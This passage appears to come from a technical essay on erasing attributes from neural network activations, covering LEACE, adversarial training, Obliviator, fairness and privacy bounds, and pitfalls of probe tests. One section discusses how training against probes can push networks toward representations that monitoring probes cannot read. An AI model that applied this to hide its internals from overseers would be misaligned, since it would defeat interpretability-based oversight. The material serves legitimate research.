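| 1 | The same probe, unchanged | An attribute that has stayed in its original direction |
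| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | An attribute that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | An attribute stored in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A probe at another layer of the same network | An attribute that a later layer has made linear again |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | An attribute present in the input or output |

If the background has been completely erased, every probe at the chosen layer should fail. If it has only moved, a probe at level 2 finds it. At block 9, the background was hidden at the first two levels and visible at the next two.

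Levels 4 and 5 test different things from the other levels. A probe at an earlier layer may find an attribute that the encoder removes completely before the chosen layer. A separate model can recognise the background in a photograph whether or not the bird classifier stores it.

Success at level 3 shows that the attribute is present, but failure is harder to interpret because the layer may encode the attribute in a more complicated way than as a product of two numbers. Suppose the layer stores s × c × d, where d is a third feature that is also +1 or −1, and stores c and d separately. No two of these numbers multiply to give s, so a quadratic probe fails if all the combinations are equally common, even though multiplying all three recovers s. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that networks may use such higher-order codes or spread an attribute over several layers, and that they have not listed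 every possibility.

### Can researchers train this way and still observe the network?

The argument for training on internal activations is that they can supply information that labels lack. The bird labels don't favour the bird over the background, but a penalty based on 64 pairs of images was enough to correct the network. In the earlier essay *intentional design*, Goodfire hopes for more from this approach, including models that learn efficiently from feedback in ordinary language. Fel and colleagues add that the ways an attribute escapes a penalty follow predictably from the training objective, and that the right kind of probe could detect each escape they observed. They conclude that researchers should study and measure these effects instead of avoiding such training altogether. They leave open whether their mostly favourable results hold for the largest models.

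The main worry is that this training damages the tools researchers use to observe a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for a team at the AI company Anthropic that methods for inspecting activations are becoming more urgent, because a model's output and written reasoning may become less informative as more of its thinking happens internally. These methods lose some of their value if training makes activations harder to read. A new probe that works only helps if someone notices that the old one has failed and has labelled examples to fit the new one. Fel and colleagues could do both because they had chosen the attribute and could place any bird on either background.

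One argument in the online discussion *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* is that probes retrained during training, for example every 100 steps, are more dangerous than frozen ones. If the probe is frozen, the attribute can move to where that probe doesn't detect it, but a new probe can probably find it afterwards. Constant retraining prevents this and may push the network towards representations that are hard to probe at all. The small network behaved this way. In the bird networks trained with the Gradient penalty, however, updating the direction every 100 steps did not hide the background, because the penalty acts on the head's sensitivity and not on what the layer contains.

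According to the same discussion, an intervention needs to be much more robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. One reason is that, in the equation for the linear network, the attribute's new copy grows in proportion to its correlation with the remaining error. In the bird training images, the bird predicts the label as well as the background does, so a network that learns to use the bird has no remaining error that the background could reduce. In the small network, the attribute carried information about the label that no other feature supplied, so training continued to favor rebuilding it. A network that has to output the attribute it hides is an extreme case, because its error on that output stays high until the later layers can recover the attribute from whatever form the encoder has left it in.

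## What does hiding the attribute cost the main task?

How much accuracy the main task loses depends mainly on how strongly the attribute is associated with the main-task label. If texts by women and men are equally likely to be positive, and the wording always determines whether a text is positive, an encoder could pass on only the sentiment label. This would hide gender completely, because the label carries no information about it, and the head would still make no mistakes. Training may not find such a solution. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, race and sentiment were unrelated, but adversarial training still lowered sentiment accuracy by almost three points.

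If 80% of the women's texts are positive but only 40% of the men's, the sentiment label is itself a clue to gender, so an activation that is independent of gender cannot fully determine the label. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, at least on data with the same association. If the association exists only in the training data, hiding the attribute can raise accuracy on new data by preventing the model from using the attribute as a shortcut, as it did on Han and colleagues' skewed tweets.

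### A lower bound on the two groups' errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the unavoidable loss is. Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates, the shares of positive labels among examples with Z = 1 and Z = 0. If h is independent of Z, the head answers "positive" at the same rate r in both groups. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and r, because each mistake changes the number of positive answers by only one. Therefore

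Err₁ + Err₀ ≥ |p₁ − r| + |r − p₀| ≥ |p₁ − p₀|

For two groups with base rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the error rates sum to at least 0.4 with any network. If the groups are equally large, the average error rate is at least 0.2.

An encoder could reach this limit by relabelling a quarter of the women's positive texts as negative and a third of the men's negative texts as positive, then passing on only the new labels. It would have to recognise both sentiment and gender to hide gender this way. After the relabelling, both groups would have 60% positive labels and an error rate of 0.2.

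The bound counts each group's error rate equally, but overall accuracy weights the groups by size. If women wrote 90% of the texts, an encoder could leave the labels of those texts unchanged and relabel two thirds of the men's negative texts as positive. The error rate would be 0 for women and 0.4 for men, but only 0.04 overall.

Partial hiding costs less. Let a be the largest possible difference between the rates at which a probe answers "woman" for women and for men. The head's output is also a probe of a kind, so its positive rates in the two groups can differ by at most a. The same argument then gives

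Err₁ + Err₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀| − a

If the best possible probe is right 55% of the time in each group, a is 0.1 and the errors in the example must sum to at least 0.3.

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on 1994 census records. The main task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, and the attribute to hide was gender. The adversary was a small nonlinear network on the last hidden layer. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between the rates at which the main network predicted a high income for men and for women.

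| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and added less than one percentage point of error. Raising the weight to 50 hardly reduced the gap further and added another 3.5 percentage points of error. Always predicting a low income would give an error of about 25%, so at a weight of 50 the network had lost about half of its advantage over a constant guess.

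The bound does not explain this loss. The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so full independence requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.197. They already summed to 0.275 without an adversary, because income is hard to predict from census records. The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the error that hiding adds, so it is most informative when the network could otherwise predict the label almost perfectly. The table also covers only the output, so it does not show how well the last hidden layer hid gender.

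Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding the attribute limits the difference between the groups' error rates if nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups and the labels contain little noise. In the census experiment this difference barely changed, which they attribute to noise and to different best rules for men and women.

### The attacker's errors

For privacy, we also want to know how often an attacker must be wrong. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, derived a lower bound from H*, the uncertainty about the attribute that remains for someone who knows h, measured in bits. Any attacker who has no other information about the attribute is wrong with probability at least

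H* / (2 log₂(6/H*))

For an attribute with two equally common values, perfect hiding means H* = 1. The formula then guarantees an error rate of at least 0.19, although the true rate is 0.5. With H* = 0.5, it guarantees at least 0.07. The formula is a convenient approximation to Fano's inequality, the standard link between uncertainty and error, which gives exactly 0.5 when H* = 1.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows H* for a real network. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss of the best adversary they found. The true H* can be much lower, since newly trained probes often recover information about the attribute that the adversary missed. The reliability of the calculated guarantee therefore depends on how strong the adversary was, though the guarantee did hold for all the methods they checked.

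They also prove a trade-off between accuracy and the attacker's advantage, which is the quantity a defined above:

Acc₁ + Acc₀ ≤ 2 − D/3 + a

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' label distributions. It is 0 when the base rates are equal and 1 when the label determines the attribute. For base rates of 0.8 and 0.4, D is about 0.125, so with perfect hiding the two error rates must sum to at least 0.04. A second version of the theorem raises this minimum to 0.06. Zhao and Gordon's bound of 0.4 is much stronger for this example.

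The paper's comparison of nine methods is more useful in practice. It uses the census records, where the attribute to hide was gender, age or education, and more than 20,000 face photographs, where the main task was predicting gender and the attribute to hide was age or ethnicity. Five of the methods train the representation against an attacker, including gradient reversal and Roy and Boddeti's entropy method. Two add random noise to protect individual records (differential privacy). The other two, ordinary training and principal component analysis, are not designed to hide an attribute.

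The adversarial methods gave the best combinations of accuracy and hiding. The noise-based methods added either so much noise that they also destroyed information about the main task or so little that the attribute stayed readable. Among the methods that hid the attribute best, gradient reversal was more stable than the entropy method and a method that alternates updates between the adversary and the network it trains against, both of which lost considerable accuracy when the adversary's weight was large. In Roy and Boddeti's own test on photographs, however, entropy hid the attribute better at the same main-task accuracy, so the ranking probably depends on the data and settings. The comparison predates LEACE and most other erasure formulas.

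### When only linear probes have to fail

These bounds assume that the attribute is hidden from every possible probe. Linear guardedness hides the attribute only from linear probes, so it restricts only linear heads. A deeper head can still use the attribute, as in BlueDot's network. However, training to hide it may lower accuracy on other features, as it seems to have done in the sphere and helix networks.

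For a linear head, the cost follows from the equal group means. Suppose the head computes a score that averages 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative texts, regardless of gender. With the base rates above, the average score is 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so it rules out this score. If the distance between positive and negative texts stays at 1 in both groups, the women's scores have to move down by 0.4 relative to the men's:

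| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of positive texts | 0.6 | 1 |
| Average score of negative texts | −0.4 | 0 |
| Group average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Positive texts by women are now only 0.6 above negative texts by men, so the head confuses them more often. Positive texts by men are 1.4 above negative texts by women, which makes those pairs easier to tell apart. But when the groups are the same size, the harder pairs are six times as common as the easier ones.

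He and colleagues give a formula for the resulting loss when the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. For example, if positive and negative texts are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC for sentiment is 0.92 within each gender. Between positive texts by women and negative texts by men, it falls from 0.92 to 0.80, and between positive texts by men and negative texts by women, it rises to 0.98. Overall, it falls from 0.92 to 0.87. The trainer can make this estimate before erasing anything, since it requires only the base rates and the AUROC within each group.

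### Hiding the attribute among examples with the same label

In the table of scores, women and men have the same average overall but different averages within the positive texts and within the negative texts. Anyone who knows a text's sentiment can therefore use the score to guess the author's gender, which is called conditional leakage.

He and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable. If the label and the attribute are associated, an activation cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label unless it loses its linear information about the label. The proof is short. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ for positive and g₀ for negative examples, whatever the attribute. The averages of the two attribute groups then differ by

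(p₁ − p₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Overall guardedness requires this product to be zero. Since the base rates differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score no longer distinguishes positive from negative examples.

The same conflict arises for nonlinear probes. If the label and attribute are associated, an h that is independent of the attribute but carries information about the label must leave the attribute partly readable among examples with the same label. Even if they are not associated, overall independence does not guarantee protection within labels. For example, if the label and attribute are unrelated, balanced yes/no values and h is their exclusive-or, h alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but h and the label together determine it exactly.

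The trainer therefore has to decide which kind of hiding matters. If the recipient of the activations is allowed to learn the label, hiding what the label already reveals has little privacy value. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the label alone predicts the attribute with an AUROC of 0.7. To see this, draw one text by a woman and one by a man. The woman's text is positive and the man's negative with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the labels are the same with probability 0.44. Counting ties as half gives 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. In general, the label alone gives

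AUROC = ½ + ½|p₁ − p₀|

An attack with an AUROC above this value proves conditional leakage. A lower AUROC does not rule it out, because hiding the attribute overall can make the attack worse at comparing texts with different labels while it still works among texts with the same label.

In principle, hiding the attribute only among examples with the same label need not reduce accuracy. An activation that encodes only the correct label meets this requirement, however strongly the label and the attribute are associated.

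Task-conditional LEACE is a formula for this goal. It calculates the covariance between the activation and the attribute separately for examples with positive and negative task labels, which gives two vectors. It then removes the directions of both vectors from the whitened activations, so it can remove up to two directions, while ordinary LEACE removes one. Fitting it requires the task and attribute labels for each example, but it can then edit new activations without any labels. After the edit, every linear score on the fitting data has the same average for both attribute groups within each task label. Across the two task labels combined, the attribute remains linearly readable to the extent that the task label predicts it.

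Adversarial training offers the same choice, depending on what the adversary receives. If it receives only h, training pushes the encoder to make h independent of the attribute overall. If it also receives the correct label, it can already use what the label reveals about the attribute, so the encoder gains only by removing what h reveals beyond that.

### Chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested the formulas on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes are a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so the two were strongly associated. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

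The activations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The attackers that had to detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis also received the true diagnosis as input. All figures are AUROCs.

| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
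| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC by 0.176. The task-conditional version lowered it by only 0.042 and hid tubes about as well as LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither version lowered a nonlinear classifier's AUROC much, so linear hiding mainly hurt linear classifiers, as the theory predicts.

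Comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of the loss from LEACE. Before erasure, the linear classifier detected collapsed lungs more easily in patients with tubes. After LEACE, it detected them more easily in patients without tubes, because the edit had lowered the scores of patients with tubes. The same shift occurred in the sentiment example, and it would be a serious fault in a medical classifier.

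Task-conditional LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without any tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.808 for LEACE and 0.886 without erasure. This suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from leaving in place the tube shortcut, which accounted for part of the original classifier's advantage.

After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. A common privacy check, which compares the best attack across all patients with prediction from the diagnosis alone, would have missed this leakage because the attack reached only 0.804, below the diagnosis's 0.886. The same check would also have made task-conditional LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally within each diagnosis.

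Some of the remaining leakage could have come from fitting the formulas on different patients from those in the test. To check, He and colleagues also fitted them on the released activations. Within the two diagnoses, the linear attacker still had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. This supports the claim that LEACE leaves conditional leakage even with perfect estimates.

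Another existing defence made it easier to tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. It raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within diagnoses by between 0.066 and 0.142 compared with no defence. The defence subtracts the average difference between the tube and no-tube groups from each activation according to whether the patient has a tube. Much of that difference comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction creates a difference between tube and no-tube patients who have the same diagnosis.

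The medical evidence comes from one pair of properties, and few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung (34 images in each test set). To cover a wider range of associations, He and colleagues used CelebA, which contains 202,599 face photographs labelled for 40 yes/no attributes. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one as the main task and the other as the attribute to hide, on activations from four image networks. The difference in base rates ranged from 0 to 0.684, but it was below 0.11 for two thirds of the pairs.

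After LEACE, attackers who knew the main-task label still recovered the attribute with average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the network. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, nearly all of it nonlinear. It reduced the main-task performance of linear classifiers by an average of 0.011 to 0.014, counting only comparisons between people with different attribute values. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the average drop was 0.031 to 0.039. Predictions of these drops made before erasure were off by only about 0.003 on average.

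Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of this cost for the strongly associated pairs. It made almost no difference for the middle third and was slightly worse for the weakest third, where it can remove two directions while LEACE removes one, and where there is little association to preserve. After correction for multiple tests, its average advantage over all 85 pairs was not significant under the test He and colleagues had chosen in advance.

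### The cost of protection against nonlinear probes

Neither version of LEACE stops nonlinear attackers. Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, aims to do so by training a small network to edit the activations of a model that has already been trained. It measures dependence by comparing pairs of texts. Let K_ij be the similarity of the edited activations of texts i and j, and L_ij the similarity of their attribute values. After centring both sets of similarities so that each row and column averages zero, the measure is

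HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K_ij L_ij

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is positive if texts with the same attribute value tend to have more similar activations than other texts. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if the activation and the attribute are independent.

Obliviator lowers the HSIC between the edited activation and the attribute while raising its HSIC with the information to be kept, which includes the original activation and, if available, the main-task labels. Between training rounds, a second step selects functions of the edited activation that vary with this useful information but have no covariance with the attribute, and passes them to the next round. Akbari and colleagues measure leakage after each round as the highest accuracy of ten nonlinear attackers, which gives a curve of main-task accuracy against leakage.

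One experiment varied the association between the attribute and the main task's label. The main task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the attribute was its author's race, inferred from dialect. In the most skewed data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. Obliviator did not use the sentiment labels in this test. The table gives sentiment accuracy in percent as Obliviator reduced the attackers' accuracy at predicting race.

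| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

Without an association, hiding race lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the strongest association, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and left the classifier only a little better than guessing. The parity gap did fall, from 0.375 to 0.067.

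Accuracy fell further than Zhao and Gordon's bound requires. If the two sentiments are equally common, the base rates in the most skewed data are 0.8 and 0.2. Accuracy can then be at most 70% under full independence, or 75% if the best attacker is right 55% of the time. Some of the extra loss is probably because sentiment is hard to predict from these activations. Akbari and colleagues also point out that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the dependence, so the eraser may remove more than it should.

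The loss on the main task also varied with the network that produced the activations. On the biographies used to test the erasure formulas, Akbari and colleagues found a smaller loss for activations from the larger language models LLaMA and DeepSeek than for those from BERT. When Obliviator was given profession labels, the loss for DeepSeek was mild. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. This is plausible for the part of the loss above Zhao and Gordon's bound, but a better model can't remove the bound because it depends only on the data.

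The last part of the erasure took the most computation. On BERT's activations without profession labels, reducing the attackers' accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 60% took about 160 seconds, and reducing it from 60% to chance took another 324 seconds.

### Reconstruction with the attribute supplied

Simai and colleagues found a way to keep more information about the main task without using its labels. They train an encoder that turns the original activation x into an edited one, z, and a decoder that has to reconstruct x. A decoder that received only z would reward the encoder for keeping the attribute, because the attribute is part of what it has to reconstruct. Their decoder receives the attribute c as a separate input, so z does not need to contain it. The loss is

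average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, c)

where d is the decoder and λ sets the strength of the hiding.

The justification comes from information theory. If z is computed from x and is independent of the attribute, then

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c)

The left side is the information z retains about the original activation. The first term on the right does not depend on the encoder. The second is the uncertainty about x that remains given z and c, and perfect reconstruction reduces it to zero. An independent edit with perfect reconstruction therefore keeps as much information as any independent edit can. Training only approximates these conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trained encoder hides the attribute.

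Simai and colleagues compared the method with Obliviator on the biographies, training new classifiers to predict gender and profession. Always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Source of the activations | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy, new method (%) | Profession accuracy, Obliviator (%) |
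|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56 | about 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | about 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | about 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | about 63 | about 81 | 66–74 |

The new method kept more accuracy on all four, although it never used the profession labels. In the earlier experiments, profession accuracy from BERT's activations was about 79% before erasure, so hiding the attribute almost completely from nonlinear probes lowered accuracy by roughly five points. R-LACE and LEACE lowered it by at most two points when hiding the attribute from linear probes. The comparison is rough because the studies used different classifiers, but protecting against nonlinear probes seems to reduce accuracy more, even with the best method here.

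The theorem assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false whenever it is associated with the main task. Simai and colleagues tested what happens then on artificial data. Each input encoded three numbers and an attribute with four values. They computed a score

s = αu + √(1 − α²)·e

where u is the first of the three numbers and e is random noise, then set the attribute according to which quarter of the distribution s fell in. Raising α from 0 to 1 takes the attribute from independent of u to completely determined by it. The other two numbers are always unrelated to the attribute.

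A nonlinear probe for the attribute stayed near chance at every value of α, the strength of the association between the attribute and u. The two numbers unrelated to the attribute remained almost perfectly predictable from z. Predictions of u gradually worsened as α rose, but z retained most of the information about u up to α = 0.5.

This loss can occur even when reconstruction is good. At α = 1, the attribute determines which quarter of the distribution u is in. The encoder can hide the attribute by storing only u's position within its quarter, and a decoder that also receives the attribute can then recover u exactly. But a head that receives only z has no information about the quarter, so it cannot distinguish a high value of u from a low one.

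## How can a probe test mislead, and what should a sound test include?

A probe may score at chance even though the layer contains the attribute, which makes the attribute seem hidden when it isn't. Many adversaries scored at chance in experiments where fresh probes later succeeded. A probe may also score well above chance when the network does not encode the attribute itself, because the activations contain something correlated with it. Successful hiding then looks like a failure, and a trainer who removes whatever the probe detects may damage the main task. Fel and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar failures in probes used to monitor language models.

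### The score can miss a real difference

Consider again an activation that is a single number x, which is 0 when the attribute is present and −1 or +1 with equal frequency when it is absent. With equally large groups, different measures give very different results:

| Measure | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss of a fitted logistic probe | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Accuracy of the rule "absent if x > 0.5" | 75% | 50% |
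| AUROC of −x² | 1 | 0.5 |

The rule "absent if x < −0.5" is also right 75% of the time. The two rules make opposite predictions for high values of x, so their advantages cancel in the AUROC, which is calculated as if a higher score always points to the same answer. The logistic probe fails for the same reason. A researcher who reports only these two measures would conclude that x contains no information about the attribute.

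Loss can also mislead when accuracy is high. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the loss is 0.673, close to chance, but the accuracy is 100%. Multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would bring the loss close to zero, so a logistic probe behaves this way only if training stopped too early or penalized large weights too heavily.

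Accuracy clearly below 50% normally counts as leakage, but it can also be an artefact. Suppose a formula equalises the group means over 1,000 texts, and we train a probe on half of them and test it on the other half, with equally many women and men in each. If the women's mean is slightly higher than the men's in the first half, it must be lower in the second half, because the overall means are equal. The probe then tends to label women as men and men as women in the second half, which pushes its accuracy below 50%. Testing on texts that were not used to fit the formula avoids this.

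### Probes that detect the main task instead

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested how a probe performs when encoding the attribute would not help the network with its task. They count a feature as encoding the attribute only if changing the attribute in the input changes the feature. In one experiment, the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". They trained the network only on examples without negation words, so negation could not help it predict the label.

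They then trained linear probes for negation on datasets in which negation and contradiction were associated to different degrees. When the two were unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which suggests that the activations contained little or no linear trace of negation. Accuracy rose as the association strengthened, although the network was the same. If the two labels agree for 80% of examples, a probe that detects only contradiction labels negation correctly 80% of the time.

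Whether this is an error depends on what the probe is meant to test. An attacker who wants to guess the attribute can use the correlation, so the leakage is real. But the probe's success does not show that the network has a separate feature for negation, or that its output would change if someone added the word "not".

We might expect a probe to use the main task's features only when they improve its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can use them even when the attribute's own features already separate the groups perfectly. For example, suppose an activation has one number for gender, g, and one for sentiment, t:

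| Author | g | t | Distance from boundary, using g only | Distance from boundary, using g + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

The sign of g identifies every author's gender, and each gender has one positive and one negative text, so sentiment alone cannot predict gender. But a logistic probe trained for long enough on separable data approaches the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. That distance is 1 if the probe uses only g and 1.41 if it weights g and t equally, so the probe eventually gives sentiment as much weight as gender. This happens because sentiment matches gender in the two texts that are closest to the boundary when the probe uses only g. The general proof requires this kind of match only among the hardest examples.

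### Removing what such a probe detects

Removing this probe's direction, as the first round of INLP does, replaces t with (t − g)/2. Consider a head that labels a text positive when t is above 0 and ignores gender. After the removal, a positive text with t = 1 and g = 3 gives the head an input of −1, so it labels the text negative, while a text with t = 1 and g = −3 gives it 2 and is still labeled positive. The removal therefore makes a fair classifier depend on gender. A second round would delete the only remaining direction, and all information about sentiment with it.

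In this example, LEACE would leave t unchanged, because t has the same average for women and men. The failure comes from using the probe's direction instead of the difference between the groups. But LEACE can damage the main task too when sentiment and gender are associated, as it did with birds and their backgrounds.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on the contradiction task, two sets of tweets and a synthetic task. In the tweets, the attribute was the author's gender or race. In the synthetic task, the network had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the attribute was sentence length. They began with classifiers trained not to use the attribute, so removing it should have had no effect. On the contradiction task, INLP reduced accuracy to chance whenever the attribute and the label were associated. On both sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. The synthetic classifier lost accuracy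 faster when the association was stronger.

Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy falls, a common precaution, did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task with 80% agreement between the labels, accuracy first fell at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began. Retraining the classifier after every round delayed the drop in accuracy by two rounds and reduced the effect of length to about 10 points, which was still more than before removal.

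These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in main-task accuracy after an attribute is erased as a sign that the network was using that attribute. In these experiments, INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had not been using the attribute.

### The result for adversarial training

For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues analyse a frozen encoder followed by a trainable linear layer. This layer's output matters only through a single number, ζ, from which a linear head predicts the main task and a linear adversary predicts the attribute. Ideally, ζ would equal t and contain nothing about gender. They prove that a different ζ can depend on gender, yet give the adversary the same accuracy as the ideal one and separate the main-task labels by a wider margin.

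Suppose hard texts have t = 1 if positive and −1 if negative, easy texts have t = 3 if positive and −3 if negative, and g is 1 for women and −1 for men. Women wrote all the hard positive texts and men wrote all the hard negative ones, but both wrote easy texts of each kind. If training changes ζ from t to t + 0.5g, the hard texts move from ±1 to ±1.5. Even after the weights are rescaled to their original length, the nearest text is 1.34 from the boundary instead of 1, so training on the main task favours the change.

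The sign of ζ is unchanged for every text, so an adversary that only multiplies ζ by a weight and uses the sign of the result has the same accuracy as before. But the easy positive texts, which all had ζ = 3, now have ζ = 3.5 for women and ζ = 2.5 for men. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, Kumar and colleagues prove that the full adversarial objective also favours a ζ that depends on the attribute.

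To measure how much a trained classifier uses the attribute, they look at its accuracy on the examples where the usual association fails, such as contradictions without negation. They compare this with a classifier trained on examples that all have the same attribute value:

score = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of the comparison classifier|

If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. In the synthetic task, the researchers could also change the attribute directly and observe the effect on the output. The two measures correlated at 0.83 and 0.95 for two levels of label noise, though the reported p-values suggest that each correlation used only about six points.

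Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task at every level of association, but the score stayed well above zero. It did not significantly lower the score on either set of tweets. On the synthetic task, the score was zero after ordinary training but positive after adversarial training. On both the synthetic and contradiction tasks, adversarial training also made classifiers that had not used the attribute start using it. Kumar and colleagues tried adversary weights from 0.00001 to 2, and none brought the score to zero, although randomly switching off units during training (dropout) helped on the synthetic task.

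A probe's accuracy would not have revealed much of this. On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy only to about the level that the association between negation and contradiction would explain by itself. That result is consistent with either complete or partial removal of negation. Testing the probe separately on contradictions and non-contradictions could show which occurred.

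The theory covers only linear adversaries on a frozen encoder. The experiments trained the whole network but also used linear adversaries, and a stronger adversary might do better. The score also describes only the output. Kumar and colleagues argue that the leakage found by Elazar and Goldberg may not count as a failure, because a network can contain an attribute without using it. This objection is reasonable for fairness, but for privacy the leakage matters whether or not the network uses the attribute.

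### What the head's answers can reveal

A layer that passes a linear probe test can still reveal the attribute through the head's answers. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out when this is possible for linear heads. If the head answers only yes or no, an observer trying to predict the attribute can follow the answer, reverse it or ignore it. Each strategy is a linear threshold rule on h, so if no such rule predicts the attribute better than guessing, the answer can't either.

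The proof therefore assumes probes that output only two probabilities, one for each side of a threshold. Ordinary linear guardedness is not enough, as the example with −1, 0 and +1 shows when the threshold is 0.5.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version based on accuracy. For two equally large groups, if no linear rule predicts the attribute with more than 50% + ε accuracy, the rates of "yes" in the two groups differ by at most 2ε. This is because an observer who sees only the answer can already reach an accuracy of

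½ + ½·|difference between the two rates|

In the example, the best rule is 75% accurate, so the rates can differ by at most 0.5. A head that outputs "yes" when x > 0.5 reaches this limit. The limit holds even if the attribute and the main-task label are strongly associated.

This protection does not extend to a head with more classes, because choosing the largest of several scores is nonlinear. In the example with one cluster in each quadrant of a plane, the head could compute the four scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂. For the point (2, 1) these are 3, −1, −3 and 1, so the head chooses the first class, the upper right quadrant. Each score has the same average in both attribute groups, but comparing the scores reveals the attribute.

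One experiment used R-LACE to hide gender in BERT's activations for biographies. For 15 random pairs of professions, a classifier's yes/no answers revealed much less about gender than the original activations did. But classifiers with more classes, trained specifically to reveal gender, recovered it perfectly with four to eight classes. This is a worst case, because those classes did not correspond to professions. Such a classifier followed by a linear probe is also a small nonlinear network, so its success is similar to that of a nonlinear probe applied directly to the layer.

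### Controls for the probe itself

A large probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In their control task, each word has a random category that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its category. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

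| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

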